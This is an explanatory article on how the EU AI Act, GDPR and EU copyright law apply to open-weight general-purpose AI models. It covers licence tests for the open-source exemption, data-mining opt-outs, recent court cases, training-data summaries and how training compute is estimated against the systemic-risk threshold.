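Suppose a non-profit in Berlin coordinates the building of a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on six trillion tokens. A university in Spain supplies the computing time. Two hundred volunteers clean the text, and the non-profit publishes the weights under its own name and a free licence. Training takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to make this a GPAI model but well below the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

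Under the AI Act, the non-profit is the likely provider, because it coordinates the work and the model carries its name. The university only supplies machines, and the volunteers place nothing on the market. If the university were named as co-publisher, the Commission might instead treat the two as a consortium, so they should settle in writing before release whether they are one. The non-profit could argue that its activity is not commercial, but relying on this would be unwise if it plans to release a new model every year. If the release meets the other conditions for the open-source exemption, complying means having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content, which is probably easier for a group of this size than litigating.

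Under the GDPR, the non-profit is a controller because it chose to collect the text and decided the purpose. The university's role depends on what it does besides supplying machines. If it stores and processes the text only on the non-profit's instructions, it is a processor, meaning it handles data on a controller's behalf, and the two need a contract under Article 28. If its researchers help choose the sources, it becomes a joint controller for that stage. If they later use the text for their own study, the university is the controller for that study.

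Most of the volunteers should have no controller duties of their own if they work on the non-profit's servers and follow its written rules. A volunteer who copies part of the dataset to a laptop and decides alone which personal details to keep is closer to the Finnish preachers. The non-profit can reduce the risk by keeping the data on its own machines, limiting access and recording who makes which decisions. Letting everyone vote on the sources in a public chat channel would be more democratic, but it could make the voters joint controllers.

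### What a court would have to decide

Christoph Winter, general editor of a new commentary on these provisions, said in *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". A case could reach the EU courts if a provider challenged a Commission decision against it or a national court referred a question. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time for either.

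Volunteers would benefit most from a ruling on whether a non-profit that publishes a model without monetising it supplies that model in the course of a commercial activity. If the Court ruled that it does not, many community projects would have no GPAI duties, and the disputes about research and coordinators would matter much less to them. Otherwise, the Court would still need to decide whether a model can keep the scientific research exclusion after public release, and who the provider is when a group has neither a legal entity nor a clear coordinator.

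The GDPR's general rules on joint control are well established, but they come from cases about preachers, shops and health apps. A court ruling on a collectively built training set would have to decide how much influence makes a contributor a controller. Casting one vote among two hundred on a list of sources is somewhere between deciding alone which sites to scrape, which is surely enough, and fixing a typo in the scraper's code, which surely is not.

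## What an open licence removes and what it leaves

Four duties apply to GPAI providers in general. According to the annotated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, Article 53(2) lifts two of them for qualifying open models without systemic risk. Providers of these models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

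An exempt project does not have to produce the technical documentation set out in Annex XI of the Act. This includes the main design choices, the origin of the training data and how the developers selected them, and the compute and energy used in training. The Act accepts published weights as a substitute, but nobody can tell from the weights how much energy training used or how the developers filtered the data. The Commission can still request information from an exempt provider, and Article 53(3) obliges the provider to cooperate.

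### The licence test

A qualifying licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and losing any one of these freedoms loses the exemption. In its guidelines, the European Commission explains what it expects of each:

- Access means that anyone interested can get the model for free. A provider may verify users for security reasons if this does not unfairly shut people out, for example because of their country of origin.
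- Use means that the provider will not charge for using the model or restrict its use through intellectual property rights.
- Modification means that anyone can alter the model, again without paying.
- Distribution means that people can pass on the model and their own versions of it. The licence may require them to credit the original developer and to keep the same or comparable terms.

The guidelines also disqualify licences that, for example, restrict use to research or non-commercial purposes, ban redistribution of the model, require an extra licence above a certain number of users, or require separate commercial licences for particular uses.

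The table applies these tests to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and to four licences that developers wrote or adapted for AI models.

| Licence | Terms that matter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone may use, change and redistribute the work if they keep the notices and mark changed files | Qualifies |
| Meta's Llama 4 licence | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta | Fails |
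| Stability AI's community licence | Companies with annual revenue above $1 million need a paid licence | Fails |
| BigScience's responsible-use licence for BLOOM | Free for commercial use, but with a list of banned uses that users must pass on | Uncertain |
| Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 | Products above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name | Probably qualifies |

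The Llama licence fails the open-source test even though hardly any company is big enough to hit its user cap, because the test depends on the licence's terms, not on how many people they affect. Stability AI's revenue cap fails both because it restricts use and because the Commission counts free use up to a certain scale, with payment above it, as a way of making money from the model.

Moonshot's licence is harder to classify. It has a threshold based on users and revenue, but a company that crosses it only has to name the model. The Commission allows attribution requirements, and its example of a forbidden threshold is one above which a company needs an additional licence.

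Responsible-use licences are the hardest to classify. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained BLOOM in 2022, wanted anyone to be able to use the model except for certain harmful purposes. One passage of the guidelines says that a licence should not restrict use beyond requiring attribution and the same terms. A later passage allows specific safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. BigScience's ban on predicting whether somebody will commit a crime fits that description well. Its ban on giving medical advice is harder to defend, since it would cover a carefully built tool for doctors as well as a recklessly built one for patients. A project that wants certainty could use Apache 2.0 and put its warnings in the documentation, though it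 would then have no contractual claim against somebody who ignored them.

The Open Source Initiative would not approve BigScience's licence, because the initiative's definition of open-source software forbids licences from discriminating against any field of use. A model can therefore count as open source under the AI Act even if most software developers would not call it that.

### Payment, personal data and usage information

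The provider must not monetise the model, which the Commission takes to cover more than charging a price for it. A provider also monetises the model if it makes users buy support or training before they can get it, or charges for a service the model needs to work. The same applies if it offers the model only on its own website and earns money there from subscriptions or advertising.

A company can sell optional technical support, extra tools or even a premium version without this counting as monetisation, provided that people can still get and use the open model freely. Mistral and DeepSeek can therefore sell hosted access to a model that anyone may also download. Donations and research grants that fund a non-profit should not count either, because nobody pays in return for access. The Commission also does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation.

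Many projects ask for a name and email address before allowing a download. The Commission treats requiring personal data like charging money, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. A project that adds the addresses to a marketing list may therefore lose the open-source exemption. Either way, it needs a legal basis under the GDPR to collect the data.

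Finally, the provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The usage information must cover at least what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and cannot do, and the tools and instructions needed to build it into a system. Publishing the weights with only a two-line description would probably not meet this requirement, even under Apache 2.0.

### Open source without open data

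None of these conditions concerns training data. People in the open-source world disagree about whether a model with undisclosed data should be called open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, adopted in October 2024, requires the weights, the code and "data information", which should be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish the data. Supporters of this compromise argue that some data, such as hospital records, cannot lawfully be shared, and that requiring publication would limit open-source AI to models trained on public-domain and openly licensed material. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free software, reply that people cannot properly study or rebuild a model without its data, and that the definition weakens a term that used to guarantee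 they could do both.

EU copyright law supports part of the compromise. Its exceptions for data mining let developers copy works but do not give them a right to publish the copies. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a Commission consultation by the non-profit Creative Commons, proposes that researchers should be allowed to share their mining datasets with the public so that others can reproduce their results. Until the law changes, a developer may be able to train lawfully on text that it could not lawfully republish. LAION partly avoids the problem by publishing captions and links to images instead of the images themselves.

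Copyright law is no reason to excuse a developer from describing its training data, because a list of sources, filters and quantities doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. The Open Source Initiative already asks for this information, and the AI Act could have made it a condition of the open-source exemption.

### The data-mining exception and opt-outs

Training on web text involves copying it, and copying normally needs the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes a definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. Anyone, including a company, may use the exception and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

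The two conditions are that the developer has lawful access to the work and that the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. For work on the public web, rightsholders should make this reservation in an appropriate form under the directive, such as machine-readable means. The copyright policy required by the AI Act must cover this opt-out.

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightsholders cannot opt out. A university can rely on this exception more easily than a company can. It is less clear whether the exception still covers a university that trains a model for research and then lets companies use it commercially.

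The commonest opt-out is robots.txt, a plain text file that a website's owner places at the top level of the site. These two lines ask one crawler, the program that fetches pages automatically, to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The file was designed to manage traffic and is a crude tool for managing copyright. It controls whether a crawler may fetch a page, not how the text is used afterwards. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training sets has to list every AI crawler by name. A photographer whose pictures are on an agency's website cannot edit the agency's file, and that file has no effect on copies of the pictures elsewhere.

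Creative Commons says that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs, that crawlers do not respect the existing tools, and that developers find it hard to work out a work's copyright status and follow the various opt-out methods. It proposes a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs. A register would particularly help small projects, which could check one list instead of interpreting millions of separate files.

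Older crawls raise the question of whether a site's later opt-out applies to them. Many open projects don't crawl the web themselves but download snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives large parts of it. Suppose a site allowed crawling in 2021 and opted out in 2025, and a project downloads the 2021 snapshot in 2026. The project can argue that the site allowed crawling when the crawler visited. The site's owner can answer that the project made a new copy after the opt-out. The Apertus team avoided this dispute by applying later opt-outs to older crawls.

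### What goes into a copyright policy

Article 53 does not prescribe a format for the policy. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the copyright duties, points providers to the Code of Practice for an idea of what compliance looks like. The Code's copyright chapter contains five measures:

1. Write the policy down in one document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it.
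2. When crawling, copy only lawfully accessible content. This means not getting round paywalls or other technical barriers, and leaving out sites that EU courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers.
3. Follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs.
4. Take steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works in its output, and forbid infringing uses in the terms of use.
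5. Give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

An open licence is supposed to allow use for any purpose, so it could conflict with the ban in the fourth measure. The Code avoids this conflict by letting open-source providers warn users about infringing uses in the documentation instead.

The measure on opt-outs covers crawlers that the signatory runs or has somebody else run for it. A project that uses only ready-made datasets would still take a risk by ignoring opt-outs, because the Act's duty to identify and respect them is not limited to a provider's own crawlers. Such a project could at least state which datasets it used, how their makers handled opt-outs, whether it removed anything itself, and how rightsholders can contact it.

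According to the guidelines, a provider that does not sign the Code must show the European Commission how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information. For a small group, signing may well be less work than arguing that other measures are just as good.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 do not have to retrain them, make them unlearn text, or recover missing information about the training data if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

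### Kneschke v LAION

European courts have begun to test the data-mining exception. In the case most directly relevant to open projects, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copyright infringement. In 2021, LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his pictures from an agency's website to check that the picture matched its caption. It later published a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. The agency's terms of use banned automated downloading, but only in ordinary English.

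The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. The judges accepted LAION as a non-commercial association that conducts AI research, so it could rely on the exception for scientific research, which does not allow opt-outs (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*). The court also relied on the general mining exception (CMS, *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*). That exception does allow opt-outs, but the judges found the agency's opt-out invalid because it was not machine-readable (Westphal and Preiss, 2025, *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules*).

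The second ground matters more for companies such as Mistral, which could not easily present themselves as research associations. But it may not protect a crawl made today. Software in 2021 could hardly interpret a website's terms of use, whereas any current language model can. Article 53 also requires providers to identify opt-outs with "state-of-the-art technologies", so a rightsholder could argue that an opt-out in plain English is now machine-readable. A cautious project would treat any clear ban its crawler finds in a website's terms of use as an opt-out.

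heise online's *AI Training* reported that the Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). It will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If it upholds the judgment only on the research ground, non-profits will have a strong precedent and companies will gain little. A ruling on what counts as machine-readable would affect everyone who crawls the web.

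In this case, LAION built a dataset but did not train a model on Kneschke's picture. The judgment therefore covers data collection and leaves open whether trained weights can be an unlawful copy.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A regional court in Munich took up that question in November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT repeated the lyrics of well-known German songs when given simple prompts. OpenAI relied on the mining exception. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court rejected this defence because a memorised lyric no longer serves any analysis, and it treated the lyrics inside the model as a reproduction. The court distinguished preparing the training data from what remains in the trained model.

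In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), Open Future argues that the court confirmed that the exception covers training, provided the training does not lead to memorisation, and that some commentators have read too much into the judgment. This reading fits the court's reasoning, but it leaves developers with a condition that is hard to meet, because nobody can prove that a large model has memorised nothing.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a commentary on the judgment, criticises the court for accepting a curated set of screenshots as proof that the songs were stored in the models, and then drawing broad conclusions from them about AI training in general. The criticism of the general conclusions is fair. But it is hard to see how a model could repeat long passages of the songs word for word without having stored them in some form.

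The judgment creates a bigger problem for open projects than for closed ones. The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing, provide information and pay damages. OpenAI can retrain its model and replace the version on its servers. If published weights contain a copy of a song, each download may distribute another copy that the project cannot recall. Filtering the output would not help, since the infringing copy would still be in the weights. Open projects therefore have a legal reason to test for memorised text before release. However, the ruling comes from a court of first instance, and other courts need not follow it.

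### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union concerns the use of articles from a Hungarian news site, run by Like Company, by Google's chatbot Gemini. One article reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When somebody asked Gemini for a summary, it added a pool with exact dimensions and a public controversy, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued, and the Hungarian court asked the EU court four questions, two of them about training.

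Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026, which the Court of Justice of the EU summarises in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles and because training is not an "online use" covered by press publishers' special right. For completeness, he adds that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that this holds unless publishers opt out.

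Advocate General Szpunar accepts that training involves making copies and concludes that the mining exception covers them. He also applies the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. Under this test, an exception must be confined to a special case, must not interfere with the normal exploitation of works and must not unreasonably harm rightsholders. In his view, the test does not require a narrower reading of the mining exception.

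The opinion is encouraging for open projects, but it is weak authority because it does not bind the Court, and Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges follow his advice completely, they will not rule on training. They had only begun to deliberate in November, and their judgment is still pending.

The rest of the opinion concerns chatbots that fetch articles while answering a question. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot could infringe publishers' rights if it got round a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer copied the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needed the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The chatbot's provider would be responsible, so a project that only publishes weights faces little risk from this part of the opinion, but one that also offered a public demonstration with web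 search would need to consider it.

### The training summary, field by field

The AI Office published its template for the training summary in July 2025. Providers must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, both on their website and wherever they distribute the model. The summary describes sources in general terms and does not list individual works.

Take an imaginary non-profit in Ghent with twelve employees. It trains a model called Heron, with 7 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP and makes Heron a likely GPAI model. Three quarters of the text comes from public datasets. Most of the rest comes from the project's own crawl of 400,000 web domains. A shortened version of its summary might look like this:

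| Field | What the provider enters | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Name and contact details, any EU representative, model version, any earlier model it builds on, release date in the EU | The non-profit's name and address; Heron 1.0; no earlier model; 10 November 2026 |
| Type and amount of data | Text, images, audio or video, with the size in broad bands; languages; date of the latest data | Text, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens; mainly English, Dutch and French; June 2026 |
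| Public datasets | Names of and links to the large ones; a general description of the others | A filtered set of Common Crawl snapshots, with link; also encyclopaedias and open-access papers |
| Private datasets | Whether rightsholders licensed data to the provider; data from other third parties | None |
| Web crawling | Name and behaviour of the crawler, period, kinds of site, most important domains | HeronBot; follows robots.txt and stops at paywalls; January to June 2026; news, forums and government sites; list of 1,000 domains attached |
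| User data | Data from people who use the model or the provider's other services | None |
| Synthetic data | AI-generated text and the models that produced it | School exercises generated with an OLMo model |
| Other sources | Anything else, such as material digitised from paper | None |
| Opt-outs | Whether the provider has signed the Code, and how it respects reservations | Not a signatory; checked robots.txt during the crawl, then removed sites that had opted out by July 2026 from the public datasets too |
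| Illegal content | Steps to remove it from the data | Blocklists and an automatic classifier |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type. Heron uses 3 trillion tokens of public text, so the cut-off is 90 billion tokens. The encyclopaedias fall below it, so the non-profit can describe them without naming them, though it has no reason to withhold the names.

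A large company has to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized enterprises must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so the cap of 1,000 applies once they have crawled more than 20,000 domains. For a crawl of 400,000 domains, a large company would list 40,000 and the Ghent group would list 1,000.

EU law generally counts an organisation as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. The definition is meant for enterprises and usually excludes those under public control. A consortium of public universities may therefore be unable to use the shorter list.

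The short list is convenient for Heron but is little help to the owner of a small blog. It covers a quarter of one per cent of the domains, and ranking by volume favours sites with a lot of text. A rightsholder who does not find a site on the list learns almost nothing. The requirement also applies only to crawling by the provider or on its behalf. A developer that took all its text from Common Crawl could name the dataset and, on the template's wording, list no domains.

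The training-data summary is only a minimum, and a fully open project can easily go further by publishing the complete list of domains it already has. When the provider trains the model on more data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### How developers refer to the Act on Hugging Face

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) of the University of Passau looked for signs that developers were responding to the Act. They collected the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched more than 4.2 million cards (the pages that describe each repository), one million discussions and 73 million commits (recorded changes) for the Act's names, abbreviation and number. Two people classified each match independently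 and agreed in 96% of cases before they discussed the rest.

Most matches for the abbreviation "AIA" did not refer to the AI Act. Many came from projects on Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands whose official code is "aia". After the researchers removed these matches and non-English texts, 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits remained. Only 0.033% of all cards mentioned the Act.

About 81% of those cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners declared that their model complied, while others told users in the EU that they were responsible for complying. Few explained how they had met any particular duty. In nine cards, the owners claimed that the Act did not apply. One owner presented the 10^23 FLOP test as a threshold in the Act, although it comes from the Commission's guidelines.

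In the discussions, 15 threads reported alleged violations, but one user opened ten of them, and others reported that user as spam in three. One thread concerned Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, open image models whose owners said they had retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements and partly to simplify their range. This is only one case, but it shows that compliance can be a reason to withdraw an open model as well as to document it.

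The tiny share of cards does not measure how many providers break the law. Many owners of the three million model repositories probably have no GPAI duties because they host only small models or light modifications of other people's models. A provider could also publish a flawless training summary without using any of the search terms. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer compliance from a mention or a violation from silence. Their study is stronger evidence that the existing statements are too vague to check. They suggest that Hugging Face provide templates and automatic checks, much as GitHub warns programmers about insecure components.

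They also suspect that some developers keep quiet because they rely on the open-source exemption, which many could not safely do. An earlier study they cite, by Stalnaker and colleagues, found that only 37.8% of the models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. Some of the others may state their terms elsewhere, but a provider that has granted no licence cannot claim the exemption, even if anyone can download the weights.

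## When an open model counts as a systemic risk

An open licence no longer reduces a provider's duties once the model counts as a systemic risk, so a project planning a bigger model needs to know where this category begins.

The Act defines models with systemic risk by their capabilities. Article 3(64) describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or its effects on, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights.

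Under Article 51, a GPAI model counts as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, especially in a model that does not exist yet, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider can contest that presumption.

### Estimating the compute

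Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each token takes about six operations per parameter. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Most of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion for each token, according to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*. The European Commission's guidelines give a formula that counts all of a model's parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For neural networks in general, the guidelines multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. Under that method, only active parameters count, because the unused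 parts of the network perform no operations. Developers also count this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) multiplies the active parameters by six and ignores the core attention operations, which came to about 2% of the total.

Whether developers count active or total parameters can determine whether a model's estimated training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, while counting all of them would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

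Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train published models, estimates that training the dense Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares that model with three smaller ones.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model the size of the larger Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 24 trillion |
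| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 trillion |

Kimi K3's model page does not give the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had used only as much text as for K2, pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. But developers now train much smaller models on far more text. The Commission's annex includes a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, and training K3 on that many would take 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, even without counting the training after pre-training. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting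 the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so it would need about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

A project can also estimate its training compute from its hardware. Under the guidelines, it multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 2,000 of them would take nearly four months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

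The share of peak speed is easy to get wrong. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, but Beam's pre-training averaged 18%, including slow periods after restarts. A project with Beam's efficiency that assumed 50% would report almost three times the compute it had used, and might notify the Commission about a model well below the threshold.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. Operations on low-precision numbers count in full, so a developer cannot lower the total by training at lower precision.

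### What else counts towards the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, before and after release, including compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

Suppose the developers of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table had used a dense model with 200 billion parameters to write practice exercises. It produced ten trillion tokens, and they kept the best trillion as part of their 15 trillion. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter for running the network, so this cost

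2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

All the compute spent on the text counts, including the compute spent on text the developers discarded, because they needed the full set to select the best part. This raises the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

The guidelines leave out publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. On that wording, the developers could stay below the threshold by publishing all ten trillion tokens, while a company that kept the same text secret would cross it. The Act's open-source exemption doesn't take open data into account, but publishing data could keep a model out of the strictest category.

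The compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is harder to estimate. The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but their general rule covers it. A calculation based only on pre-training tokens leaves it out, even though it can be a large operation. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers for the model to work in) while training and evaluating K3.

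Some compute does not count:

- safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model
- experiments that teach the developers something but whose results they discard
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one

The last exclusion matters most for open projects, many of which distill small models from large ones. A distilled model may gain much of the larger model's ability, but its developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger one. A project that merges several models or starts from existing weights, however, has to add the compute used to train them.

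### Notifying the Commission

The two-week period for notifying the Commission usually starts before a model reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the provider already knows that the model will reach it. Developers have to reserve machines well in advance for a training run of that size. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

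For a public consortium, an award of supercomputer time could start the two-week notification period if the approved plan already implies a training total above 10^25 floating-point operations. Waiting to notify until the weights are uploaded would be far too late.

A project whose estimate falls below the threshold still has to keep a running total of the model's training compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life. Updates count as work on the same model, so a project could publish at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and cross the threshold a year later. Community projects are particularly at risk of missing this, because different teams may run the pre-training and the later fine-tuning. Someone has to be responsible for adding up the compute across those teams.

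In the notification, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it reached the estimate, including any approximations. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The Digital Omnibus did not change this procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which follows the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 and marks amended passages, shows no amendments to that article.

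### Arguing that a model is an exception

Along with its notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Suppose a consortium trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, mainly in Europe's smaller languages. That takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model's benchmark scores are similar to those of models from two years earlier, the consortium can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so it helps that this model is only 20% over. Before training finishes, the provider can submit forecasts based on smaller runs.

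This would be much harder for the leading open models, because they are only a few months behind the closed frontier. The guidelines do not specify how far behind a model must be. A strict reading of "match or exceed" would exclude a model that trails the leaders by any clear margin. But the Act refers to the most advanced models in the plural, and a model that would have led the field a few months ago is probably still one of them.

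A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk and that the provider must keep reducing it. This rule makes particular sense for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards after downloading the model.

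A provider must still meet the duties while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider, who must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends a draft decision and gives the provider a chance to respond. After a rejection, the model counts as having posed systemic risk from when it met the threshold. A project that published early, expecting to win, would then have been in breach all along.

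The Commission accepts that the standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so a model can stop meeting it as others improve. Article 52 lets the provider of a designated model ask for a reassessment after six months, but it has no equivalent procedure for a model classified because of its compute. The Act lets a provider argue against that classification "with its notification", which suggests that it has only one chance. An open project that expects its model to be outdated soon should therefore make its case in that notification.

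### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a GPAI model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
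- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

None of these criteria has a fixed weight. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls for an overall assessment, so a model trained with modest compute could count as a systemic risk because of what it can do.

Cybersecurity tests could provide such evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. That result is relevant to designation whatever the model's training cost, though one test in one field would hardly be enough to decide it.

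Reach is harder to assess for open models. The Act presumes a high impact on the internal market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. A company that sells access can count its customers, but people who download weights or get them from a friend may never register with the developer. Tens of thousands of firms could use an open model without triggering this presumption. However, the presumption covers only one of the criteria for systemic risk, and the Commission can use other evidence of a model's spread.

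Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider, so the developer of a model below the threshold does not have to guess whether it will be designated. If the weights are public by then, some of the duties come too late to affect the copies in circulation.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Readers can check that list to verify a claim that the Commission has designated a particular model.

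### How well compute measures capability

The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. Training compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Benchmark scores come later and depend on which tests people choose. Compute also correlates reasonably well with ability across models of the same generation.

Training compute tracks ability much less well across generations, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, took about a sixth of that and is generally the stronger model. Moonshot says that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If so, a model built like K3 and trained with just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would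 be about as capable as one built like K2 and trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI also tested how accurately it could estimate training compute from benchmark scores, using models whose true figures it knew. Its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, above it. That gap is within the method's ordinary error. The error was larger for DeepSeek-V2, whose scores suggested more than four times its actual compute.

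Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get better answers by computing for longer before they reply. For this reason, Epoch AI gave up estimating these models' training compute from their benchmark scores.

More and more developers can afford to train models with 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, contains 33 models estimated to be at or above that level and another 22 that might be. Only a few have public weights, among them Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2. The number must have grown since, as developers have released many larger models. In separate research forecasting model counts, Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to deal with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time.

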